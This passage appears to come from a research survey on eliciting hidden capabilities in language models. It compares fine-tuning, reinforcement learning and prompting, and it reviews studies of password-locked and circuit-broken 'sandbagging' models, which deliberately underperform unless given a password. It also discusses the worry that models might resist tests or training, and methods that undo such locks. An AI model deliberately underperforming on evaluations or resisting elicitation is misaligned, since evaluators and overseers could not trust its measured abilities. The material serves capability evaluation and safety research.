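There is also a general relation between the two objectives. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) cites work by Qin and Springenberg that treats supervised fine-tuning as maximising a loose lower bound on the objective of reinforcement learning. To derive such a bound, let q(y) be the probability that the source of the demonstrations produces output y, and let R(y) be 1 if y is correct and 0 otherwise. Since u ≥ 1 + log u for every positive u,

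$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,R(y) \;\ge\; \sum_y q(y)\,R(y)\left(1 + \log\frac{p_\theta(y)}{q(y)}\right)$$

The left side is the model's success rate. The right side depends on θ only through the average log-probability of correct demonstrations, which is what supervised fine-tuning maximises. Training therefore raises a lower bound on the success rate, but this bound can be far below the actual rate once the model differs from the source. For example, if the model makes a correct output ten times as likely as the source does, u is 10, but the bound uses only 1 + log 10 ≈ 3.3.

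**The data are finite.** The average loss on n examples only estimates the average loss over the whole task. With fifty translated sentences, the weights with the lowest loss may fit quirks of those sentences. More data shrink this part of the shortfall but do not fix a badly chosen objective.

**The optimiser is local and stops early.** Gradient descent only uses the slope at the current weights, and the tester can only run a limited number of steps. Pretrained models seem to be easier starting points than Bai and colleagues' untrained network. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of pretrained models and found that many of the altered models did better on particular tasks, though often worse on others. These improvements were more common near the weights of larger models, and trying random changes and keeping the best was an effective way to train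 them.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a less favourable result from a similar search. For each of 18 models, the researchers tried 300 random changes, kept the 20 that scored highest on one set of maths problems, and tested those on another set. The search found real improvements in only 12 models, and on average only a fifth of the 20 changes helped on the new problems. The paper's explanation is that random changes find good weights only when the region containing them is wide. Gradient descent can also reach narrow regions if the slope leads there.

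### Searching weights and searching text

Even with these problems, weights are easier to search than text. One backward pass through a network gives the slope of the loss for every weight and takes about as much compute as a few ordinary runs. The optimiser can then change billions of weights slightly, all at once. The text of a prompt can't be changed slightly in this way, because there is no token halfway between "translate" and "interpret". A 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about a million possible single-token changes, and measuring each one exactly takes a separate run.

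Prompt search methods can recover some of the lost information. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes AutoPrompt, which uses gradients to choose promising tokens, and another method that trains a soft prompt and replaces its vectors with the nearest real tokens at each step. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization with Instruction-focused Heuristic-based Search Algorithm* (2025) covers methods that have a language model criticise and rewrite the prompt, or that combine and mutate prompts as in evolution. These methods can work well, but they approximate information that weight search gets directly.

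Supervised gradients have a further advantage when success is rare. If y is the only correct output, supervised training follows the gradient of log p(y), while reinforcement learning follows, on average, the gradient of p(y) itself:

$$\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y) = p_\theta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)$$

At a success rate of 1 in 100,000, the average reinforcement learning step is 100,000 times smaller than the supervised step. Liang and colleagues likewise proved that, in their model, the reinforcement learning update towards the correct answer equals the supervised update multiplied by the probability of answering correctly. But supervised training needs someone to supply the correct answer, and for the hardest tasks nobody may be able to.

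### When every attempt fails

In practice, a low success rate often gives no reinforcement learning signal at all. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, explain this for a common family of methods. The model makes n attempts at a problem, with rewards r₁ to r_n, and the size and direction of the update for attempt i depend on its advantage:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

If every attempt at a problem fails, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training. Qu and colleagues gave a 4-billion-weight Qwen model 32 attempts at each problem in a large maths dataset, and it failed all 32 on more than half of the problems.

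Suppose that, with a plain prompt, a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, and that the tester can afford 32,000 rollouts, perhaps 32 on each of 1,000 problems. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success is

$$(1 - 10^{-5})^{32{,}000} \approx e^{-0.32} \approx 0.73$$

So there is about a 73% chance that the run ends with the weights unchanged and a measured score of zero. If some prompt lifts the success rate to 5%, the same budget gives about 32,000 × 0.05 = 1,600 successes to learn from. A model like this would be a counterexample to the dominance claim for reinforcement learning. The ability is there, one prompt reveals it, and training from the plain prompt will probably miss it. (Later sections give measured cases, with models trained to hide a skill and with chess.)

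The results also contain much less information when success is rare. A pass-or-fail result with success probability p gives −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average. At 5%, that is 0.29 bits per result, or about 9,200 bits over 32,000 rollouts. At 1 in 100,000, it is 0.00018 bits per result, or about 6 bits in total. Rollouts can also take a lot of compute. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* uses 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for an attempt with long reasoning. At that length, 32,000 rollouts take 320 million tokens.

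Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured how the starting success rate affects the result. They trained models to produce a particular film quotation and another model to solve one maths competition problem. They used one reward that counted only complete success and another that also gave credit for getting close to the quotation or completing a step of the solution.

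| Task and model | Success before training (%) | After, reward for full success only (%) | After, reward for partial progress (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | – |
| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | nearly 50 |
| Quotation, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | – |
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| Maths problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.92 | 10.2 | 92.2 |

The starting rate matters a great deal, but there is no simple threshold for success, since two of the models started near 4% and ended far apart. Clay and colleagues conclude that rewards for partial progress can teach behaviour that the original model almost never shows, but their evidence is weaker for models that start from zero. After they trained the maths model away from the correct answer until its success rate was 0%, neither kind of reward raised that rate, although the model relearned some of the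 intermediate steps. Partial credit also requires a grader who can recognise progress, which was easy to arrange for a single problem with a known solution.

Theoretical work supports this. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define a coverage coefficient by dividing the best achievable model's probability of giving a response by the original model's, and taking the largest such ratio over all responses. If the best model is nearly certain to give an answer that the original gives once in 100,000 attempts, the coefficient is about 100,000. For a simplified class of models, they prove that any algorithm in their framework needs at least about that many samples in the worst case, unless the penalty for moving away from the original model is strong enough to make the problem easier. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*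 (2026) proves that when only the final outcome earns a reward, improving much on the original model can take a number of reward checks that grows exponentially with the length of the answer. Checking the answer after every token can avoid this exponential growth.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises a prominent view that reinforcement learning mostly makes successful behaviour already latent in the original model more likely. This would be a serious limit for a developer who wants new abilities, but a tester only wants to bring out existing ones. The tester's difficulty is that an ability that appears in 5% of attempts with one prompt may almost never appear with the prompt used for training.

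There are ways around a zero success rate, but they don't all work reliably. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found that several specialised methods, including one with denser rewards, failed on a graph-search task if the original model never succeeded. Adding easier versions of the task worked. Qu and colleagues got the opposite result in maths, where adding 256 easy problems to 256 hard ones lowered accuracy on the hard ones from 13.6% to 8.2%. The results may differ because of how closely the easy and hard problems were related. When Qu and colleagues paired one hard problem with one easy one, a related easy problem sped up learning slightly and an unrelated one slowed it down a lot.

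To solve this, they put the opening of a human-written solution in the prompt for half of the training examples. The model could then sometimes succeed, and the improvement carried over to problems without the hint. Its chance of solving a hard problem within 16 attempts rose to 42.5%, compared with 32.9% after training without hints. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method for a commercial model, in which the developer gradually removes the hints during training.

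### What each kind of test assumes

A tester has to decide whether to believe a low score. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, classified capability tests by the assumptions needed to trust them.

| Kind of test | What has to be true for a low score to mean low ability |
|---|---|
| Prompting, with no fine-tuning | The model performs about as well as it can when asked |
| Reinforcement learning on the task | The model's attempts include good ones for training to reinforce |
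| Supervised fine-tuning on i.i.d. examples | Gradient descent changes the model in the normal way |

Prompting needs the strongest assumption, because nothing in the procedure corrects a model that does worse than it could. Reinforcement learning discourages underperformance, but only through the attempts the model happens to make. I.i.d. supervised training doesn't depend on the model's exploration, because the examples are fixed in advance. Hubinger's main worry in all three cases is that a model might resist the test or its own training, but he expects this to be very difficult under i.i.d. supervised training until models are well beyond human ability.

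Testers still need reinforcement learning for tasks that they can grade but can't demonstrate. For some of these, Hubinger suggests supervised training on weak examples first, so that some attempts succeed, and then reinforcement learning. He also accepts that reinforcement learning can find methods that humans wouldn't demonstrate, such as exploiting a bug in an arcade game. A model that fails to learn the human way of playing might still be able to get the high score, so the two kinds of training partly test different abilities.

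In the same year, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith hypothesized that, with rare exceptions, if a model that isn't wildly superhuman can do a task, and people can check whether it has done it, then existing training methods can get the model to do it. This is close to the dominance claim. He imagines a computer that will show a blue banana on its screen only if someone hacks it. Nobody on the team knows how to hack it, but anyone can see the banana. If the hypothesis is true and the model never produces the banana after training, it probably can't.

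The main argument for the hypothesis is that the knowledge is already in the weights and the check provides a training signal. But if every attempt at the hack fails and nobody can demonstrate a successful one, it isn't clear what gradient descent should reinforce. This exploration problem is the main argument against the hypothesis. Carlsmith was unsure whether the hypothesis is true, and also stated a weaker version limited to tasks that people can already do. That version is much easier to believe because people can demonstrate those tasks. Even if exceptions are rare, a tester who can't tell in advance which tasks are exceptions can't fully trust a low score on any particular task.

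### When fine-tuning removes underperformance

Redwood Research is more worried about ordinary failures of supervised training than about the one that concerns Hubinger. Its essay sets out what a developer would need to show before relying on fine-tuning. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it must also be likely to underperform on the training tasks. Underperformance in training must lead to a higher loss or a lower reward. Training must then remove it, or at least enough of it that the rest fits within a safety margin.

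The training signal may not penalise underperformance if humans can't demonstrate the model's best strategy. Redwood Research gives an example from RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, where AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts. A model trained to copy those experts might give up a strategy that suits it better. Reinforcement learning lets a model find its own strategies, but human graders may not recognise good work in areas where the model is better than they are.

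Unsuitable demonstrations can make a model worse. When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on complete human-written solutions to hard maths problems, its accuracy on AIME 2025, a competition for strong school students, fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. On the hard problems, the fine-tuned model reached 2.0%, compared with 13.6% for reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on demonstrations that started with human steps and continued with the model's own successful work reached 5.1%. The human solutions were correct but written in a very different style from the model's own reasoning. Long reasoning traces in a suitable style are hard to produce, so a tester can't always fix this by getting better demonstrations.

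Even a good training signal may be too scarce. Expert demonstrations are expensive, and a developer may be able to afford only a handful. Also, if a model underperforms on just one training task in a thousand, fixing that may hardly change the average loss, even though the task could be the one that matters most for safety.

Fine-tuning may also fail to find abilities that training didn't directly produce. Redwood Research imagines a model that keeps learning while it works by updating an internal memory. It might learn to do this on tasks that last days, and then also be able to do it on tasks that last a month. Training it directly on month-long tasks could fail, since gradient methods for this kind of network often don't converge over long sequences. Fine-tuning might therefore miss an ability that the right situation would reveal. This case is speculative and applies more to networks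 with that kind of memory than to ordinary transformers.

In an appendix, Redwood Research gives a reason to be optimistic about fine-tuning on only a few examples. Suppose a model does badly in an evaluation but well on a very similar task in real use. Something in the input must account for the difference, such as the wording of the question or signs that the task is real. If that difference contains little information, a small change to the weights might be enough to cancel it, by suppressing the internal effect of the evaluation's wording and producing the activations that real use would have caused. Gradient descent might find some other solution, but the existence of such a simple one suggests that a few examples could be enough. Removing a model's habit of refusing requests, for instance, takes very few.

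The same reasoning applies to a prompted and an unprompted model. A 20-token prompt contains at most about 340 bits, at 17 bits per token. If demonstrations supplied one useful bit per token, 17 demonstrations of 20 tokens each would supply that many bits. Pass-or-fail results would take at least 1,200 rollouts to do so at a 5% success rate, and about 1.9 million at a success rate of 1 in 100,000.

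Gradient descent may still fail to use the information. The multiplication network was trained on 80,800 problems with their final answers and still got stuck. Redwood Research considers the argument in its appendix plausible but not proven. It thinks the strongest evidence would come from experiments in which researchers deliberately hide an ability and measure how much of it fine-tuning recovers.

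## Tests on models with deliberately hidden abilities

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models, which do a task well if the prompt contains a certain password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model.

The dominance claim is normally hard to test because nobody knows a model's best prompt, so nobody can tell whether fine-tuning has matched it. Here the researchers knew that the password worked, so they could fine-tune the model without it and compare the new score with the score the password gave. The password counts as a reasonable prompt because it contains no help with the problems themselves.

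### How to lock a model

Locking needs a source of good answers, π^strong, and a source of poor ones, π^weak. For problems x drawn from a distribution 𝒟, the training data are

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x,\, y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{weak}}(x)\} \;\cup\; \{(\text{pwd} + x + \text{pwd},\; y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{strong}}(x)\}$$

Each problem appears twice in the training data, once alone with a poor answer and once between two copies of the password with a good answer. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on these examples trains the model to answer well only when the password is present.

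The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the examples with poor answers, the prompt included a wrong password, such as a chess opening or a remark about swordfish. The model therefore had to learn to recognise the exact password rather than just any odd text around the problem.

| Task | Problems | Model that received the lock | Weak model it imitated | Good demonstrations for unlocking |
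|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Maths (the MATH dataset) | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Critiques of faulty code | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | Reference critiques |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers |

For the critiques, GPT-4 put mistakes into working programs and explained the mistakes. The locked model had to say what was wrong, and its critique passed if it was close enough in meaning to GPT-4's explanation, as measured by a text-embedding model. A fifth task, with invented functions, used small networks trained from scratch.

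The researchers used separate problems for locking, unlocking and measuring. They also fine-tuned each weak model on good answers before using it, because otherwise it often made no meaningful attempt at the task.

### Unlocking with demonstrations

On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Greenblatt and colleagues achieved the single-demonstration result by training on the same demonstration hundreds of times. They tried 256, 512 and 1,024 passes and kept whichever number gave the best average test score over three runs. Choosing by test score favours fine-tuning, but probably only slightly, because there were only three options.

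MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations. In a summary of the work, Roger and Greenblatt suggest that this is because a multiple-choice answer provides so few bits. A choice among four options carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so 300 answers carry at most 600 bits. A single 600-token program would also carry 600 bits at one useful bit per token, the rate assumed in the previous section's estimate.

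Fine-tuning on good demonstrations brought accuracy close to what the password gave on code, maths and MMLU. The MMLU result fairly directly favours weight search over prompt search, because fine-tuning unlocked the model when a worked example in the prompt did not. The MMLU prompts already included a correctly solved question, but locking had taught the model to answer badly anyway.

After fine-tuning, the model's critiques still scored well below those it wrote when given the password. The good critiques in the locking data came from a strong model trained with reinforcement learning, while the demonstrations for unlocking were the reference critiques, which the locked model had trouble imitating. When Greenblatt and colleagues used the strong model's critiques as demonstrations instead, the gap nearly closed. So the locked model could write good critiques, but the reference critiques were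 poor demonstrations for eliciting them. In terms of the earlier split, this looks like a problem with the objective.

Weak demonstrations caused a similar problem. Locked models trained on answers from LLaMA-7B, a weaker model, did better than LLaMA-7B itself, probably because they couldn't copy all of its mistakes. But they often scored far lower than they did with the password, however many demonstrations they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of a test for dangerous capabilities in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. A low score after that kind of training could partly reflect the earlier model's limits.

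The locking data contain good answers, so fine-tuning may only have to bring back something the model has recently practised. In one variation, the researchers trained a model to give good answers to maths problems in English and poor ones to problems in Spanish with plain-text formulas. A few good Spanish demonstrations were enough to unlock correct Spanish answers, although the locking data had contained none. This only partly answers the objection, because the model had recently practised solving the problems well in English.

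### Demonstrations from one subject area

An evaluator may have good demonstrations for only some of the problems that matter. To simulate this, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from one area and tested them on the others. They divided MATH by topic (algebra, geometry and numbers) and by difficulty, and MMLU into four broad subject groups. They also locked one model's abilities in both code and maths, then tried to unlock both by training on only one.

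Training on a narrow range of problems usually worked as well as training on the full range. Transfer was essentially perfect on MATH, while on MMLU it depended on the area. Training still transferred when each area had its own password, which the researchers had thought might prevent it. They suggest that "give the true answer" is a more prominent idea inside the model than "give the true answer in biology". However, the separate locks worked less well, especially for difficulty levels, which are hard to tell apart. Models with separate locks did better without the password and worse with it than models with a single lock, so they were an easier test.

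In another experiment, the researchers left one area out of the locking data, then tried to unlock the model by training it only on demonstrations from that area. They report that the lock had spread to the omitted area anyway, and that these demonstrations unlocked the model no faster than usual.

Transfer can fail almost entirely when the lock covers only one task. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test), Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied two locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on a set of hacking challenges. Training Cedar on one answer to a science question raised its score on the hacking challenges by 17 percentage points. Training Oak on other tasks barely changed its hacking score, but training it on one demonstration of a hacking challenge raised the score by about 35 points.

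The training signal can explain the difference. Wherever Greenblatt and colleagues found good transfer, the model was also underperforming on the training examples, so reducing the loss meant weakening the lock. Oak already did about as well as it could on the other tasks, so those examples didn't penalise the lock. This is Redwood Research's condition that a model which underperforms on the test tasks must also be likely to underperform on the training tasks. An evaluator who can't get demonstrations of the dangerous task itself can't easily tell whether this condition holds.

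### Unlocking with rewards alone

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to unlock the models without good demonstrations, using only pass-or-fail grades. Training started from the locked model's poor answers.

One method was expert iteration. In each round, the model made one attempt at each of 640 problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 attempts, choosing at random between ties. The model made 32,000 attempts over 50 rounds. Filling the training set with correct answers requires a success rate of at least about 10%. At 1%, only about six of the 64 examples are correct, and the rest are wrong answers chosen at random.

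The other method, iterated DPO (direct preference optimisation), trains the model on pairs of answers. In each of 12 rounds, the model wrote two answers to each of 1,100 problems, for a total of 26,400 answers. Whenever one answer in a pair was right and the other wrong, training made the right one more likely relative to the wrong one.

Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques, provided the starting answers were good enough. Maths went worse. A model that imitated Pythia-1B on maths problems was so bad at them that it failed to find good solutions to learn from. At the extreme, the researchers locked models to output tokens from a fixed random distribution, and reinforcement learning could not recover the ability. (One DPO run did rise above chance after its first round, which surprised them.)

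The random lock is a measured example of the exploration failure described in the previous section. An evaluator who concluded from this run that the model couldn't do the task would be wrong.

Even the successes may overstate how well reinforcement learning would work on a real model. The weak models had been trained on good answers, so their attempts gave reinforcement learning some signal, but a real model's default behaviour might give none.

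Reinforcement learning often reached high accuracy in fewer steps when the researchers first fine-tuned a locked model on a few mediocre answers from Pythia-7B. This supports Hubinger's suggestion of training on weak examples before using rewards. Replacing the pass-or-fail grade with a finer score helped less. It sped up learning somewhat, but on code it eventually made the answers worse, because the score came from another model that sometimes gave high ratings to programs that didn't work.

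### Unlocking by memorising weak answers

As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on answers from the same weak model that the locked models had been trained to imitate. Accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks, even though these answers were no better than the ones the models already gave and so should not have helped.

The effect was easiest to see when a model trained repeatedly on very few examples. In one case, the team locked a version of DeepSeek Math 7B to imitate a small StableLM model, then trained it for 200 steps on two of StableLM's answers. The DeepSeek model solved more problems after this training than before.

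There is still no full explanation, but the team tested several.

- **Lucky tokens.** Even a poor answer has some good parts, such as a correct step. The strong behaviour predicts those tokens better than the weak imitation does, so memorising them pulls the model towards the strong behaviour. When the researchers trained only on tokens that the weak imitation predicted better, the effect fell by about half. It was also larger when the weak model was more capable, as this explanation would predict.
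- **Damage to the lock.** Any disturbance to the weights might break the lock before it breaks the ability. The team thinks this is unlikely to be the main cause.
- **Less random output.** Memorising an answer might make the model's output less random in general, and the correct answers might be the least random behaviour it knows. Adding low-randomness weak answers to the locking data, under a separate password, did not reduce the effect.
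- **Something peculiar to passwords.** This can't be the whole story, because the effect also appeared in models that had only learned to imitate the weak model and had no password.

Another suggestion is that the model learns the memorised answers as exceptions and otherwise returns to its earlier, better behaviour. That would fit the effect being strongest with few examples, but it doesn't explain why further training so easily undoes the effect of the much larger set of locking examples.

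If two bad answers can partly unlock a model, good demonstrations might sometimes work because the lock is fragile, which would make the main results poor evidence of how well training finds hidden abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues think this accounts for only a small part of their results. The gains from weak answers were much smaller than those from good demonstrations, and were largest with four times as many passes as in the main experiments. Reinforcement learning also worked well in settings where weak answers had no such effect. For MMLU, they removed the problem by locking the model on correct answers instead of another model's answer probabilities. They found no method that worked for every task. Repeatedly memorising weak answers during locking made the effect disappear, but fine-tuning on about 2,000 more weak answers brought it back.

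### Are artificial locks too easy to undo?

Fine-tuning often makes shallow changes that more fine-tuning can reverse. If such changes hid the abilities in these tests, recovering those abilities is weak evidence that fine-tuning can recover abilities hidden for other reasons.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with transformers of 18 million weights, small enough to train from scratch. Each input gave four digits and listed functions from a set of 32, which the network had to apply to the digits in order. The weak answers were computed as if 16 of the functions did nothing. Some networks learned the task first and were locked later by fine-tuning. Others trained on the mixed data from the beginning, so they learned the task and the lock together.

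Networks locked from scratch needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same accuracy. They also seemed not to show the memorised-answers effect, though the researchers call that result preliminary. All the networks eventually unlocked, and they still needed only a small number of demonstrations. This suggests the main results are somewhat too optimistic, though probably not by a large factor. But this was a toy task, and even these networks had been trained directly on the good behaviour.

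That practice is the most important difference between password-locked models and models with ordinary hidden abilities. A password-locked model has seen many good answers to this kind of problem, so they are easy to elicit. A model with an ordinary hidden ability may never have done the task well in training. It may have to combine knowledge from many places, and its underperformance may depend on the context in more complicated ways than whether one sentence is present. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore consider their results less informative about accidental underperformance than about deliberate underperformance. Roger and Greenblatt add that ordinary hidden abilities could instead be easier to elicit, because ordinary models haven't been trained to resist elicitation and general training on good answers in a few areas often improves performance in many others.

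Later work on the inside of locked models gives more reason to think the locks are simple. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, compared the internal vector h at one layer when a model was underperforming and when it was answering well. Let v be the direction (of length 1) from the average underperforming state to the average good one, and t* the average position of the good states along v. They then ran the underperforming model with one change:

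$$h \;\mapsto\; h + (t^{*} - h \cdot v)\, v$$

This sets one number, the position of h along v, and leaves the rest of that layer's vector unchanged. In 33 runs on models of 7 to 8 billion weights, with locks created by prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, one such edit at a well-chosen layer restored a median of 96% of the lost accuracy. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) moved this number in a small Qwen model from its locked value towards its unlocked one. Accuracy stayed low until about 60% of the way and then jumped.

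If changing one number undoes the lock, it makes sense that gradient descent can undo it from a handful of examples. Password-locked models are therefore a reasonable stand-in for prompts that act as a general instruction, like the masterful-translator sentence, which may also work by moving the model into a different state, but a poor one for prompts that supply many separate pieces of information.

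### Results with newer models and harder locks

Fine-tuning has continued to work well on ordinary locks. Le and colleagues locked eleven models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on school science questions. They measured how much of the gap fine-tuning closed:

$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy after fine-tuning} - \text{locked accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with the password} - \text{locked accuracy}}$$

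Average recovery ranged from 90% to 103%, and nine of the eleven models reached at least 99%. Size made no obvious difference.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) report a contrary result in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They used locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. Some also had a harder kind of lock, called circuit breaking, in which extra training pushes the model's internal vectors away from their original values whenever the password is missing.

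| Method | Ordinary lock, base model (% correct) | Ordinary lock, instruction-tuned model (% correct) | Circuit-broken, base model (% correct) | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned model (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Starting the model's answer for it | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
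| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

On the ordinary locks, a simple prompt beat full fine-tuning by about 30 points, the opposite of what the dominance claim predicts. The most likely reason is that fine-tuning had too little data. In their main comparison, which used other models, Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on only four demonstrations. If they used about as few here, the result is consistent with fine-tuning needing hundreds on MMLU.

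Their other experiments support this reading. They told Qwen3-32B in its prompt to underperform, then tried to restore its performance. On science questions, the model scored 87.1% with five worked examples in the prompt. After full fine-tuning on four demonstrations, it averaged 77.0% across five runs, with a standard deviation of 32 points, because some runs worked and others failed badly. With sixteen demonstrations, it averaged 91.8%, with a standard deviation of one point. An evaluator who fine-tuned on four demonstrations only once could easily have got a misleadingly low score.

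The evidence on circuit breaking conflicts. Le and colleagues built their own circuit-broken models and found that fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap, although the models still had the ability, since accuracy with the password was within four points of its level before any locking. This is a counterexample to the dominance claim, because a known prompt worked and fine-tuning mostly failed. But in the table above, fine-tuning the circuit-broken base model did nearly as well as the best prompt. Scoring might explain part of the disagreement. When Le and colleagues edited the internal vectors of a released circuit-broken model, the edits seemed to recover 89% of the gap if only the answer letter was scored, but 35% if the text also had to be coherent. Circuit breaking is a deliberate defence, and it isn't clear that ordinary training would ever hide an ability in this way.

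Fine-tuning can also raise a model's score above its original ability. Taylor and colleagues fully unlocked both of their 70-billion-weight models with one correct demonstration of the task, repeated many times. Like Greenblatt and colleagues, they warn that password locks may be unusually easy to remove. But the gain on Oak's hacking challenges was 35 points, compared with 13 from the password, and some models with no lock also improved, including one that gained 10 points on the science questions. At noughts and crosses, the opponent always played the same way, so the model could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration. Most models rose to nearly 100% as a result, and their scores no longer measured what they could do before training.

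## How little training is enough, and when training teaches something new

The noughts-and-crosses scores raise the opposite worry, that fine-tuning may beat every prompt because it adds an ability. Its score is then only a loose upper bound on what prompts can reach. Suppose a tester takes a model with almost no French and fine-tunes it on a million translated sentences. The model will probably translate well afterwards, and no prompt for the original model would have scored higher, but the score mostly reflects what the model learned from those sentences.

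For dangerous abilities, a loose bound errs on the side of caution, but it could lead a developer to restrict a model needlessly or misjudge who could misuse it. A model with a dangerous ability that nobody has prompted correctly poses a very different risk from a model that lacks the ability, as *Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper on telling the two cases apart, points out. Someone using a text interface might stumble on the right prompt, but they can't supply a million training examples.

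Training surfaces an ability if the model already had it in latent form and teaches it otherwise, but some cases are a mixture. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on made-up facts about 256 subjects, each with eight kinds of attribute. If the subjects were landmarks, one attribute might be the country and another the year of construction. Filler tokens between subject and attribute indicated which kind of attribute came next. The network learned the facts, but given bare pairs like "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," it almost never answered correctly, because it couldn't infer from the examples that the answer should be a country. After fine-tuning on bare pairs for half of the subjects, it could answer for the other half too. It already had the facts about those other subjects, so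 fine-tuning must have taught it a new way to retrieve them.

### Training only a few numbers

A tester can limit how much training could teach by limiting how many numbers it may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, measured how much of the benefit of full fine-tuning remains when only N randomly chosen parameters can change:

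$$R(N) = \frac{\text{score with } N \text{ trained parameters} - \text{score before training}}{\text{score after full fine-tuning} - \text{score before training}}$$

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. An S-shaped (logistic) curve fitted the relationship, and the pattern held across task formats, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models. For example, if the curve were logistic in the logarithm of the number of trained parameters, with 50% recovered at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000, training 1,000 would recover about 81%. The second tenfold increase would therefore add less than the first.

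A hundred parameters at 16 bits each can hold at most 1,600 bits, less than a 200-token prompt can hold. That is too little to store much new knowledge, so whatever training them recovers was probably mostly in the model already.

Reinforcement learning can work with even fewer. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank the LoRA adapter to

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

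Here U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions of the existing matrix W, and the P_i are random matrices that stay fixed. Training changes only the numbers v_i, which many matrices in the network can share. Thirteen of these numbers take up 208 bits, about as many as 12 tokens of text. Training them with reinforcement learning on the GSM8K maths problems raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 76% to 91%, and training 120 numbers raised it to 95%. The run made about 90,000 graded attempts (7,500 problems, four attempts each, three passes), so the adapter's size limited learning much more than the supply of rewards did.

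Morris and colleagues also trained the model on harder problems and tested it on six benchmarks, four of which are shown here.

| Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| 7.6 billion (all weights) | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 55.2 |

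The untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K here, a figure from earlier work, but 76% in the experiment above. The test setup alone therefore seems to change the score by about 12 points, which is most of the 15 points gained by training 13 numbers. A better prompt might have gained about as much. The competition results are harder to explain this way. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, but training 13 numbers recovered about two thirds of the average gain from full fine-tuning.

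Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for instance towards longer answers. They also found that Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen's original training included similar problems. All these results are for maths, so they may not carry over to other subjects.

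The number of parameters needed also depends on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 parameters reached only 83% on GSM8K, and with 120 parameters it reached 84%. Morris and colleagues argue that demonstrations contain many irrelevant details of wording, and the model has to use capacity to learn them because nothing marks them as irrelevant. A reward reinforces only features that go along with success.

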